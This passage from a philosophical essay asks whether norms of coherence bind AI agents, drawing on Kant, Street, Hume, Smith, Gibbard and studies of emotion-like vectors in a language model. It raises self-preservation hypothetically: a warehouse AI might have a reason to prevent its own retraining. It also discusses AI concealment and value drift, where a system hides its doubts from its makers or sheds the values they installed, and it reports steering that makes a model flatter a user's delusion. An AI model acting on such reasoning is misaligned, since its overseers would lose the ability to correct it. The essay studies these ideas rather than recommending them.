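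Sanwoolu relies on this version of Kant's principle because the others refer to humanity or to an autonomous will. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems have no such will, but argues that they don't need one to follow the principle. When banking software overpays a customer, we can say that it performed incorrectly without blaming it. We could assess a Kantian system in the same way. Kant's rules also require judgment about which features of a situation matter, and Sanwoolu suggests that transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a mechanism that does the same job by responding to context.

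The proposal is sensible as engineering, though D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, cautions that an AI system governed by moral rules of this kind need not be safe. Sanwoolu denies that AI systems are autonomous because their behaviour comes from code, training objectives and data. This argument is weaker, since Kant thought that human behaviour has a complete causal explanation too. As Korsgaard reads him, we must regard ourselves as free when we deliberate, whatever the causal explanation. A machine's autonomy therefore depends on whether it ever takes up the standpoint of deliberation. Jo, in *Can AI Will?*, proposes a more relevant condition, that a moral agent must be able to ascribe desires to itself.

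Even if Sanwoolu's proposal works perfectly, it gives the machine no reason to be coherent. The system conforms to the rule because its makers chose it. The universal-law test also does not rule out circular preferences. It would stop the buying agent from promising a supplier prompt payment that the firm did not intend to make, since such promises would be worthless if everybody made them. But the maxim "swap a contract for one that is better on two criteria out of three" passes because every buyer could adopt it, even though brokers would profit from the resulting trades.

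## Humean constructivism and the agent's own values

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that truths about reasons depend on an agent's practical standpoint, but she denies that every standpoint leads to morality. She thinks that what an agent has reason to do follows from what that agent happens to value. She calls this view *Humean constructivism*, after David Hume, who denied that reason alone can tell us what to want. It might supply an account of what it takes for something to matter to an agent and what follows when it does, which the argument from loss lacked.

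### How values produce reasons

According to Street's *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), a fact is a reason for an agent to do something when the judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons. Suppose a buyer judges that a long warranty is a reason to sign a contract, but also judges that warranties are worthless when the supplier is about to go bankrupt. If this supplier is about to go bankrupt, the warranty is not a reason for that buyer to sign.

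Scrutiny needs rules, and Street holds that these rules describe what it is to judge that one has a reason. She can't say that they hold independently of every standpoint, because constructivists reject norms of that kind. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates her view with a version of one of her examples. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, but doesn't realise that only a plane will get her there in time. She still has a reason to take a plane, because judging that she has reason to reach Rome includes judging that she has reason to take the means, whatever they are. If she instead knows that she needs a plane and sincerely insists that she has no reason whatsoever to board one, then on Street's view she hasn't made a judgment about reasons at all, so she isn't mistaken about her reasons.

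So means-end coherence binds anything that values something. The traveller doesn't need a further reason to be coherent, since her reason to board the plane comes from her reason to be in Rome. This avoids Kolodny's complaint that caring about the tidiness of one's attitudes is fetishistic.

But the rule runs only from ends to means, which brings back the problem of Ava, the AI system that believes it ought to poison the city's water. For Street, the belief gives Ava a reason only if it survives scrutiny. If nearly everything else Ava values depends on people having clean water, the belief doesn't survive, and Ava has no reason to poison anyone. A single faulty belief therefore can't create a reason, but if training gave Ava a whole set of values that support the belief, Street would have to accept that Ava really has a reason to poison the water.

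### Coherent eccentrics

Street accepts conclusions like this. She calls such agents *ideally coherent eccentrics* and thinks their reasons look less absurd once we imagine the agents in detail. The most famous is an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun and has no other value that counts against it. On Street's view, he has conclusive reason to torture people. Korsgaard draws a stronger conclusion from agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks even a Mafioso fails as a rational agent, because he can't justify his conduct on universal principles. Street, by contrast, thinks most of us have reasons not to torture because human beings happen to value similar things.

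Another eccentric comes from Derek Parfit. A man cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses two interpretations that Street distinguishes. If the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, his preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later stages are then effectively in conflict. If he remains indifferent when Tuesday comes, he is coherent, but it is doubtful whether something he doesn't mind at all is agony. We can also imagine a man who hates the pain on Tuesday and still endorses his decision to have it then. He is a harder case for Street, because he suffers and his decisions are consistent.

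Street's most sympathetic treatment is of an ideally coherent anorexic who values a trim figure above everything else, including her life. Street suggests that if long talks convinced us that she was consistent and had no illusions about the facts, we might say "Go for it." That is easier to say to her than to Caligula, because she harms only herself. Critics think Caligula is wrong, not just someone we must stop, because his victims' pain is a reason for him to stop whether or not he cares about it. Street can reply that *we* have excellent reasons to stop him. But people who are more certain that Caligula is mistaken than they are of any theory of reasons will reject her view, and closer attention to his psychology is unlikely to change their minds.

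Suppose that an AI system runs a warehouse and values, above everything else, having a prime number of boxes on every pallet. It knows the facts, and none of its other values count against this one. On Street's view, it has a reason to stack boxes in sevens and not in eights. If the firm plans to retrain it, and the new version would stack in eights, the system may also have a reason to prevent the retraining. Means-end coherence has authority over the system, and this makes it more of a threat. We can't argue it out of its value by pointing to an inconsistency, because there isn't one. We can suspect that a human eccentric has more ordinary values underneath, but we have no grounds to suspect this of a machine. We could still say that the system is dangerous, that its makers were careless and that we have every reason to switch it off, but on Street's view we couldn't say that it was ignoring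 a reason of its own.

### Whether a trained system values anything

Street describes the practical standpoint as that of any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, better or worse, "whether at a reflective or unreflective level" (quoted in Maclure 2020, *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*). This condition is less demanding than Korsgaard's, which requires an agent to step back from its desires, so more machines might meet it.

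The buying agent probably doesn't value anything. Suppose it signs contracts through a web form, and the supplier adds a step that requires a code sent by email. The agent has recorded that it needs the code, and it has access to the email account, but it stops without getting the code. It resembles the traveller who knows that she needs a plane and sees no reason to board one, so by Street's standard it doesn't value signing the contract. If it values nothing, it has no reason to fix its circular preferences.

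A language model in the same job would look for the code, or ask the supplier to accept a signature by post. This is some evidence that it values getting the contract signed, but Street also requires it to judge that it has a reason, and there is no agreed test for detecting such judgments in a neural network. Michael Bratman has argued, in response to Street, that an agent's standpoint need not consist of evaluative judgments. If standing plans and policies were enough, a machine could more easily have a standpoint.

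It can also be unclear which values a system has. A model might write that it values honesty above profit, then choose profit whenever it has to choose between them. Since Street derives reasons from values, if we are unsure what the model values, we are also unsure what it has reason to do.

### How far the formal rules reach

Street's formal rules require taking the means to one's ends and being logically consistent. Maclure complains that she relies on coherence to work out what a standpoint implies but leaves the details vague. Maclure would fill them in with John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which we adjust general principles and particular judgments until they support each other. To reach a view on assisted dying, for example, we would consider our settled judgments that patients may refuse life-saving treatment and that doctors may sedate the dying. This method can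 resolve many questions, but it doesn't include the axioms of decision theory.

Transitivity might follow from logical consistency. Suppose an agent judges that contract A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If "better than" is transitive by its meaning, as "longer than" is, these judgments are contradictory. But the agent might judge only that it has most reason to take A *when the alternative is B*, and likewise for the other two pairs. These three judgments are consistent if the reasons for an option can depend on what the agent turns down for it. Maurice thought his reasons for choosing a holiday depended on the alternative, and he still valued things. So Street's formal rules forbid such a circle of judgments only for agents that judge their options to be better or worse in themselves.

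Independence and completeness are even harder to derive. People with the common preferences in the Allais choices violate independence but obviously value money, and someone can value both an old local supplier and a low price without having ranked them. All of these people clearly make judgments about reasons.

An agent's own values can still give it a reason to follow a norm that isn't part of what it is to value something. A more sophisticated buyer that valued its credits would have a reason to escape the money pump, but if it enjoyed trading more than it valued its credits, it would have a reason to keep swapping.

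### When a standpoint conflicts with itself

Street resolves some conflicts between values by asking which value is more deeply the agent's own. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, and she is allergic to them. The judgment about her life takes priority because it and many of her other judgments support each other.

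This makes sense for a person, whose deeper commitments usually reflect more of what she cares about. With a machine, an engineer can create depth artificially by training it on thousands of documents that connect low prices with prudence, fairness and the survival of the firm. A concern for price would then override most of the machine's other values. Street can reply that every agent's values come from somewhere. But a few stray values might include the only ones the machine's makers ought to have kept, and it isn't obvious why being outnumbered should count against them.

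In other conflicts, neither judgment is more deeply held. In the central example of *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, you judge at lunch that you ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that you ought to have the salad and not the soup, and you are fully aware of both judgments. On Street's view, neither is a genuine judgment, so you seem to have no reason to order either dish, even though you know that both are cheap and filling.

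The paper considers several repairs. One is that a reason to have lunch is also a reason to take any *sufficient* means to it. But if you ought to relieve your hunger, killing yourself would be sufficient too, and you have no reason to do that. We could make an exception for means that you judge you have no reason to take. But if we made the same exception for necessary means, the woman who didn't know she needed a plane could lose her reason to go to Rome just by judging that she has no reason to fly.

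Suppose the more sophisticated buyer's judgments form a circle when A, B and C are all available. The same rule supports each judgment, so none is deeper than the others. If they cancel out, the buyer has no reason to favour any of the contracts. It still has a reason to sign one of the three, because only that will get it boxes, and the paper allows Street a reason of this kind. This seems good enough for buying boxes, but it means that the buyer can pick a contract at random and carry on, and that the circle by itself gives it no reason to change its preferences.

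### A believer who makes exceptions

Street is also a constructivist about *epistemic reasons*, which are reasons for believing something that bear on whether it is true. Yet she has claimed that constructivism about practical reasons follows from every standpoint. Guardo argues in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that she can't hold both views.

Her claim rests on an argument called the *Darwinian Dilemma*. Natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. Realists, who think that truths about value are independent of us, have to say how selection is related to those truths. If there is no relation, our values could match the truths only by luck. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truths, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis. It competes with the simpler hypothesis that certain values led our ancestors to behave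 in ways that helped them reproduce. Street concludes that realists have conclusive reason to become constructivists.

Guardo points out that this argument relies on standards for belief, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and accepting what one's other beliefs make very likely. If constructivism is true of epistemic reasons, these standards bind only believers whose own standpoint supports them. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually accepts what her beliefs make likely, but not when doing so would make her severely depressed. She is peculiar but still a believer. Concluding that her values match the truth only by luck would make her severely depressed, so the Darwinian Dilemma gives her no reason to stop being a realist.

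Guardo doesn't think this is a serious problem, because actual realists accept the usual standards. That reply is weaker for artificial believers, because engineers could build one like Shannon. For example, they could train a model to reason well except when the conclusion would embarrass the company that made it.

Shannon also raises a doubt about means-end coherence. Street treats that norm as part of valuing, so she doesn't derive it from standards an agent might lack. But an agent might reliably take the means to its ends except when they involve telephoning someone. It sees no reason to make the call even when it knows that nothing else will work. It would be strange to say that this agent values nothing. If it does value things, valuing requires means-end coherence only most of the time, and the norm may not bind the agent when the means is a phone call.

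### Debunking a machine's values

The Darwinian Dilemma is an *evolutionary debunking argument*, which uses the origin of our values to cast doubt on them. In an example from *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it. If natural selection affected our values in a similar way, it is unclear which values we should give AI systems. The usual proposal is human preferences, but the argument casts doubt on those too.

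Constructivism seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't require our values to match anything independent of us. Dale and Saad give two reasons for caution. First, constructivism itself is supposed to be true regardless of anyone's attitudes, so evolution may have distorted our judgment about it too. Second, an agent's own standards can count against values with certain origins. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief after fully informed reflection on how it evolved. Evidence about how it evolved is then evidence against it, even for a constructivist.

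An AI system could apply the same reasoning to itself, since it may know that people chose its values and that people often influence others without much regard for truth. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who keeps quiet about doubts until it is safe to explore them. They think capable systems will probably encounter debunking arguments whatever their makers do. A system that accepted every such argument would soon lose the values its makers intended. Changing its values too little is usually safer than changing them too much, so they suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree.

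For a Humean constructivist, whether an AI system should give up a value because of its origin depends on the system's other values. If the system cares about boxes arriving on time and has no view about where values ought to come from, it has no reason to drop this concern just because engineers gave it the concern. If it also believes it shouldn't keep values that others installed for their own convenience, it may have a reason to drop it. So coherence can require an agent to abandon what its makers wanted it to value, and a more coherent system won't necessarily have more stable goals.

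### Reasons and shmeasons

The warehouse system with its prime numbers disagrees with us about what reasons there are. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta considers artificial beings that differ from us more deeply, because they guide their conduct by a different standard instead of by reasons. We can call this standard *shmeasons*. Suppose that someone's pain is a reason to help but not a shmeason to help. We and the artificial beings can agree about both facts, and neither side has a false belief, but we help and they don't.

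We might tell artificial beings who use shmeasons that they ought to use reasons instead, because there is more reason to do so. They can answer that there is more shmeason to use shmeasons, and they would also be right. Dasgupta argues that nothing in reality settles which standard to use. In a 2020 draft, he concluded that questions of AI ethics have no right or wrong answers, because they depend on which ethical concepts we use. A realist could reply that reasons, unlike shmeasons, are a special part of reality. But Dasgupta has also argued that such special properties would have no authority over us. The artificial beings could ask why they should care about these properties, much as Enoch's shmagent asks why it should care about the aims of agents.

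Standards of conduct aren't equally good just because each one is justified by its own criteria. A horoscope that predicts its own accuracy is still worse than a weather forecast, and we can show this by checking their predictions against what happens. But it is hard to think of a similar test for standards of conduct that doesn't already rely on one of them.

This argument is much weaker against means-end coherence than against morality. Suppose the artificial beings had conclusive shmeason to go to Rome but never had any shmeason to take the steps that would get them there. Shmeasons couldn't guide them to Rome or anywhere else, so they wouldn't be a rival to reasons. Any standard that can guide conduct must usually lead from ends to means. This supports Street's view that the norm is part of valuing, without assuming that reality favours one standard over another.

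Rivals to the other norms are easy to describe. One group of machines might maximise expected utility while another follows Buchak's rule, and each group could run warehouses for years and regard the other as irrational. The same is true of machines with complete preferences and machines with preferential gaps. Dasgupta's argument therefore threatens independence and completeness about as much as it threatens morality. Transitivity is a little more secure, because a standard that permits cyclic preferences can fail to settle a choice among three contracts, but the machines could add a tie-breaking rule.

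Street could accept much of this, since she never claimed that one set of values is correct for everyone. But it would still limit what we can conclude from her theory about a machine that uses shmeasons. We could prove to such a machine that it has a reason to give up its circular preferences. It could agree with every step and still go on swapping contracts, just as we can agree that Victorian etiquette required gloves without wearing them.

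## Sentimentalism, sympathy and the approval of coherence

If a machine can accept every step of a proof that it should be coherent and still go on as before, perhaps people aren't moved by such proofs either. *Sentimentalism* is the view that normative judgments rest on feelings such as approval and sympathy. Its classic statement is David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where Street found the idea that reasons depend on what an agent values. Sentimentalists also find in it an explanation of why people approve of some ways of choosing and not others.

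### Preferences that reason cannot condemn

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason only discovers what is true and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay a debt, and the answer moves him only because he already wants something that depends on it. A desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything. Being angry, Hume thinks, is no more about how things are than being thirsty or over five feet tall. So a desire can't be false or contradict a truth. We may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief about what exists or what will bring about an end, but the mistake is in the belief. Hume concludes that people don't go against reason if they would let the whole world perish to spare one finger a scratch, or if they prefer what they admit is their own lesser good.

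This seems to clear the buying agent of irrationality. It has made no mistake about prices, delivery or warranties, and its three preferences can't contradict one another as beliefs can, because preferences aren't true or false. Many philosophers who call themselves Humeans still treat transitivity, or at least means-end coherence, as a demand of reason, but Hume's argument supports neither. He thinks that once we see that a means won't work, our desire for it gives way "without any opposition", so we need no norm requiring us to drop it.

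Hume therefore has to explain why people feel that reason is against them when they act foolishly. He suggests that some desires are so calm that we mistake them for reason, which also produces little feeling. When someone saves for old age instead of giving in to tonight's temptation, a calm passion, not reason, has defeated a violent one, and we call this strength of mind. The unease people feel when they notice that their preferences are circular could be another calm passion. If so, a machine could lack it without making any mistake.

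### The common point of view

Hume's *sympathy* is a mechanism for sharing feelings rather than a kindly attitude. We see the signs or causes of someone's feeling, infer the feeling, and form an idea of it so lively that it becomes the feeling itself. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume says that watching someone lay out bandages and heat irons for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. Because of sympathy, the pleasure of strangers pleases us, and we approve of characters that benefit the people around them.

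But sympathy weakens with distance. We feel more for our neighbours than for people in distant countries, yet we approve equally of the same qualities in both. Hume answers that we correct for distance. A diligent servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we don't call the servant more admirable, because we know how we would feel about Brutus if we stood as close to him.

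We make this correction because we need to talk to each other. Suppose the firm's warehouse managers judged suppliers only by their own feelings. One supplier reaches Leeds on time and Hull late, so the manager in Leeds calls it reliable and the manager in Hull calls it hopeless. They would contradict each other, and a manager who moved from Leeds to Hull would have to reverse the verdict without learning anything new. Hume thinks that people could never converse on reasonable terms if each spoke only from their own position, so they adopt the common point of view of everyone who deals with the person they are judging.

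This demand for consistency doesn't come from reason. It requires that a verdict not change merely because the speaker or the speaker's situation has changed. But it doesn't require transitivity. Both managers could take the common point of view and agree that one contract is better than another when it wins on two criteria out of three. They would never contradict each other, but they would both rank A, B and C in a circle.

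Hume can nonetheless explain why circular preferences seem defective even when nobody exploits them, which the argument from loss had trouble explaining. He observes that we admire a well-planned house that nobody will ever live in, and a good man locked in a dungeon, because the imagination passes easily from a cause to its usual effect. We may likewise disapprove of a buyer with circular preferences because we imagine the money they would waste, even if nobody ever offers them the trades.

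Hume can fairly easily explain why people may rightly judge a machine by such norms, which is a separate question from whether the norms can motivate the machine. On his account, approval depends on effects on people, and the firm's managers have feelings even if the buying agent has none.

The second is harder, though language models make it look easier than it is. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of two options often changed which moral violations a model ranked as worse. People who want to converse with the model have good reason to demand that it correct this. Hume allows that when our feelings are too stubborn to correct, we correct only our language. A model trained on human conversation could learn the corrected language without having any feelings to correct. It would then conform to the norm without acting from sympathy.

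### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith thought that approval depends mainly on whether our feelings match those of the person we are judging. We imagine ourselves in that person's place and approve if we can share the feelings behind their conduct. To judge ourselves, we imagine an *impartial spectator*, an onlooker with no stake in the matter.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith uses this spectator to explain prudence. The spectator doesn't feel the agent's present appetites, so a pleasure that the agent will enjoy in a year interests the spectator as much as one available now. The spectator therefore finds it absurd to sacrifice a large future good for a small present one, and approves of an agent who waits, with some admiration because few people manage it. Smith thinks that distant pleasures interest us so little that they would never outweigh present ones unless we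 also felt that we deserved this esteem for waiting.

Suppose a human buyer can save £10 today or £12 next week, and values a saving by dividing it by 1 + t/2, where t is the delay in weeks. The £12 is worth £8 now, so the buyer takes the £10. If the same two savings are 52 and 53 weeks away, they are worth about 37p and 44p now, so the buyer prefers the £12. That preference will reverse when the year is up. The spectator compares £10 with £12 and favours the £12 in both cases.

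Smith's account therefore supports consistency over time. *The Politics of the Self* (Lenman 2009) quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's definition of consistency as "the adherence throughout to what we have accepted", and the impatient buyer fails to adhere. The spectator asks for more than consistency. A buyer who takes a fifth off the value of a saving for every week of delay values next week's £12 at £9.60, and so prefers the £10 whether the choice is near or a year away. This buyer never reverses a preference, but the spectator still disapproves. Later in the book, Smith says only that the present and the future are "very nearly the same" to the spectator, which might excuse a little impatience.

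Transitivity doesn't follow, because the spectator is useful for being equally distant from every moment, which doesn't help to rank three contracts that all start on the same day. The buying agent even passes Lewis's test, since it has three preferences and sticks to all of them. The spectator would object when the agent pays a broker three credits to get back to C, because the swaps look absurd when viewed together. But that is an objection to *trading* in circles, and it assumes that the spectator shares somebody's wish to keep the credits, presumably the firm's.

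Smith's account gives even less support to expected-utility theory. He thinks we suffer more when our situation worsens than we enjoy when it improves, so prudence aims first at security. A buyer who feels this way may refuse to swap A for B when it holds A, and B for A when it holds B. Expected-utility theory can accommodate this by treating "losing A" as part of the outcome, but the same kind of redescription let Maurice escape transitivity.

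The norm would also have little force. Smith says that ordinary prudence earns only "a certain cold esteem", and that mere imprudence earns compassion, neglect or contempt but never hatred. If the authority of coherence comes from the spectator's approval, an agent could often have more important things to do than be coherent.

### Praising a chest of drawers

Smith objects to Hume that we can't approve of a person the way we commend a chest of drawers. Both may be useful, but approving of a person also involves a sense that their feelings are appropriate. An engineer could make the buying agent treat present and future savings alike by deleting a line of code. The agent would then act as a prudent person does, but the spectator would have no self-command to admire, because the agent has no appetites to restrain.

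On Smith's account, then, we may judge the machine, but only as we judge furniture. People can take such judgments very seriously. Smith describes a man who sells a watch because it loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for a better one, though he is no more punctual than anyone else. He cares more about the watch's perfection than about the time. A perfectly coherent ranking may appeal to people partly for the same reason, and an engineer who shares the man's taste could spend a great deal removing a circular preference that costs the firm nothing.

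Whether the norm could motivate an artificial agent depends on whether the agent can care about being judged. Smith imagines a person who grows up without any society. This person might see their prudence as a well-made machine and their imprudence as a clumsy one, but this would be only a faint matter of taste. They would feel no shame, because shame involves the idea of someone else who judges us. A language model has something like this idea, since it can predict that a user will disapprove of its answer, but it could predict this without minding the disapproval.

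### Gibbard on accepting norms

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) keeps the idea that normative judgments express states of mind but drops the requirement that these states be feelings. According to his *norm-expressivism*, someone who calls a choice rational is not describing it but expressing acceptance of norms that permit it. Gibbard calls this a first approximation in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*. On this view, an engineer who calls the buying agent irrational is expressing acceptance of norms that forbid circular preferences.

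Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, describes acceptance of a norm as whatever state makes people *avow* the norm in free discussion and lets it *govern* what they later do, think and feel. Gibbard thinks the capacity to accept norms evolved because it helped our ancestors coordinate. People who could discuss what to do if a stranger stole their food, and then act on what they agreed, would have fared better than people who could only react. Such discussion works only if speakers hold each other to consistent positions, so the demand for consistency is part of the capacity.

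If normative judgments aren't true or false, it is hard to see how they could be inconsistent. Gibbard's solution is to treat each judgment as ruling out combinations of norms and facts. Suppose someone judges that circular preferences are irrational and that the buying agent's preferences are circular:

| | Its preferences are circular | Its preferences aren't circular |
|---|---|---|
| Norms forbid circles | left open | ruled out by the second judgment |
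| Norms permit circles | ruled out by the first judgment | ruled out by both |

The two judgments leave open only one combination, in which the agent is irrational. Someone who makes both judgments and denies that the agent is irrational rules out every combination.

Sinnott-Armstrong asks what is wrong with inconsistent normative judgments. People who think that normative judgments can be true can answer that inconsistent ones can't all be true. Gibbard can't say this, so he answers that others will stop taking an inconsistent speaker seriously, and the speaker will lose the benefits of discussion. But often nobody notices an inconsistency, and people don't stop talking to their boss because the boss's views conflict. This objection is at least as strong for machines, because users keep consulting chatbots that contradict themselves, so a chatbot may lose nothing by being inconsistent.

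Gibbard's later book *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats the judgment that something is the thing to do as a plan to do it. This makes the demand for consistency easier to understand, since conflicting plans are hard to live by, whereas most people can live with mixed feelings. But it doesn't obviously rule out the buying agent's circular preferences. The agent could plan to take A if the choice is between A and B, B if it is between B and C, and C if it is between C and A. These plans are for different occasions, so the agent can carry out all of them.

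### Whether a machine could accept a norm

Gibbard defines accepting a norm by what acceptance does, so his definition doesn't automatically exclude a machine without feelings. The machine would need to avow norms and be governed by them as a result of discussion. Language models readily avow norms, but this is weak evidence that they accept them. Sinnott-Armstrong describes students who defend extreme libertarianism in class without believing it, just to see whether they can do so consistently. A model that argues eloquently against circular preferences may similarly not accept the norm it defends.

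Governance is better evidence, but it raises a problem for Gibbard. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that someone can conclude, after full discussion, that they are morally required to declare their betting income, and still have no motivation to do so. If accepting a norm implies being governed by it, this person hasn't accepted the norm, which seems wrong. If acceptance doesn't imply this, Gibbard loses the link with motivation that made his view distinctive.

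For machines, it seems better to keep the link between accepting a norm and being governed by it, but allow exceptions. Suppose a language model agrees in conversation that circular rankings of delivery routes are a mistake. If it then corrects a circular ranking of packaging contracts without a reminder, the discussion has governed its behavior, at least for that session. If it never makes any such correction, we have no reason to think it accepted the norm, whatever it said. The original buying agent takes part in no discussions, so it accepts no norms.

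We can still judge an agent that accepts no norms. Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm as a *requirement of rationality* from accepting it as an *existential commitment*, such as a personal decision not to drink. Someone who accepts a norm as a requirement of rationality also accepts higher-order norms that require everyone to accept it. With an existential commitment, the person's higher-order norms permit alternatives. People who accept the norm against circular preferences as a requirement of rationality can therefore apply it to an agent that doesn't accept it. The distinction also suggests that completeness could be accepted only as an existential commitment. A manager might resolve to rank every pair of suppliers, yet think it reasonable for other managers to leave gaps.

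Sinnott-Armstrong objects that this analysis starts a regress. I might require everyone to accept a norm and yet regard that requirement as optional, in which case I need a third-order norm to rule this out, then a fourth, and so on. This is a problem for an analysis of what "rational" means, but less of a problem in practice, because few people have views about norms beyond the second or third level.

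### Blackburn's grid

Simon Blackburn, another expressivist, argues in *Ruling Passions* (1998) that the axioms of decision theory are a grid we place over people's conduct to describe it, not instructions for how to act. Suppose a woman refuses to betray her partner in crime, although betrayal has the higher payoff for her in a game theorist's table. She needn't be irrational. The table has probably left out something she cares about, such as loyalty. Once we correct the table, her choice is the one with the highest payoff. "Maximise your expected utility" is therefore no use to her as advice, because we work out her utilities from what she chooses.

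This resembles Davidson's view that an interpreter has to assume coherence, but it makes the axioms less like rules. If they are only a grid, then the grid doesn't fit the buying agent's circular preferences, but the agent hasn't broken a rule. We can either describe the options more finely or describe the agent in some other way. Any criticism of the agent has to come from our own respectable desire for a buyer that can choose among three contracts and whose choices we can predict.

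### Whether sentiment makes the norms arbitrary

The obvious objection to all these views is that feelings could have been different. If coherence matters only because people approve of it, it would stop mattering if they came to approve of incoherence instead. Gibbard (2007) accepts part of the reasoning behind this objection. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, he allows that two people could agree on every empirical fact, make no error of logic, and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting.

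Blackburn replies that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, not because we disapprove of it. If everybody came to approve of it, it would still hurt them, so by our present standards it would still be wrong. Similarly, someone can hold that circular preferences are bad in a buyer because they leave it unable to settle on a contract, which would be true however anyone felt. Sentimentalism explains why we make such judgments, but it doesn't tell us to consult our feelings whenever we make one.

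The sentimentalist account works for circular preferences, because almost everyone agrees about them. It works less well where feelings differ. Many people still like the common choices in the Allais problem after hearing that they violate the independence axiom. Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, made the same choices at first, then rearranged the lottery tickets in a table and decided that he had been mistaken. If approval ultimately decides whether a norm binds, people who still approve of those choices have no obligation to revise them as Savage did.

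The reply also doesn't motivate a machine that doesn't share our sentiments. We can call its circle a fault, and mean that it would be a fault whatever anyone felt, but the machine may be able to state our reasons perfectly and remain unmoved by them.

### Psychopaths and moral zombies

Sentimentalists often support their view with evidence about psychopaths, who feel little guilt and respond weakly to other people's distress. Many can reason well and recite moral rules, yet seem to have little motivation to follow them. This suggests that feeling, not reason, motivates people to follow moral rules. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals, unlike ten other patients, failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked more than a hundred prison inmates to sort acts into these two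 categories, telling them how many were moral wrongs, and found that overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the inmates did. Jeanette Kennett has also pointed out that many autistic people find it hard to read others' feelings yet are highly conscientious.

Psychopaths also serve their own interests poorly. Hervey Cleckley's classic 1941 description included poor judgment and a failure to follow any life plan. Smith could attribute this to their indifference to the spectator's approval. A rationalist could reply that their reasoning must be impaired as well, in which case they don't show what reason is like without feeling. Machines help to separate the two explanations. A scheduling program feels nothing and keeps to a plan for years, so an agent can *conform* to prudence without feelings, though it might still need them to care about prudence.

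Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are *moral zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz holds that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent, because nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it. In her view, an algorithm's "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She argues that something that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

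The point about pain doesn't apply to coherence, since one can understand what is wrong with circular preferences without having felt anything in particular. But if valuing requires feeling, as the other claim has it, then no insentient machine has ends of its own, and means-end coherence gives it no reasons. People who disagree with Véliz about machines will usually reject this premise. "A list with numbers" describes the buying agent well, but it is less clear that it describes a system that defends a goal against objections and finds new ways to pursue it.

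### Emotion-like states in language models

Recent work shows that some language models have internal states that behave a little like emotions. In 2025 Chenxi Wang and colleagues traced the emotional tone of models' answers to particular components of the network. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how such states affect the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the activity that the emotions had in common. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern that they could measure in the model or add to its activity.

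They then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower. To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, the researchers added a vector while the model was reading about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second.

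Something that works like a feeling can affect what a model chooses, as Hume thought real feelings do in us, but the effect doesn't necessarily make the model more coherent. If the "blissful" vector is active when the model reads about an activity on Monday but not on Tuesday, the model may rank that activity differently on the two days. Tak and colleagues found that inducing emotions in models modestly reduced their coherence. Warmth can also distort judgment. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally disagreed politely, but with the "loving" vector turned up, it encouraged the belief. This resembles the partiality towards whoever is nearest that Hume's common point of view is supposed to correct.

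Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence that the model feels anything. The vectors also differ from human emotions in ways that matter to a sentimentalist. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting mood. The same vectors are active whether the emotion belongs to the model's own character, to the user or to someone in a story. In Hume's terms, the model clearly has something like the idea of another's passion, but nobody has shown that this idea ever becomes a passion of the model's own.

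The study includes one example that hints at unease about inconsistency. During a training task, the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. The "panicked" vector became active and the model recounted, a little like a person who is bothered by a contradiction and checks the figures. But the researchers found the example by searching for passages where the vector was most active, and they didn't test whether the vector caused the recount. The contradiction was also between two numbers, not between the model's own preferences.

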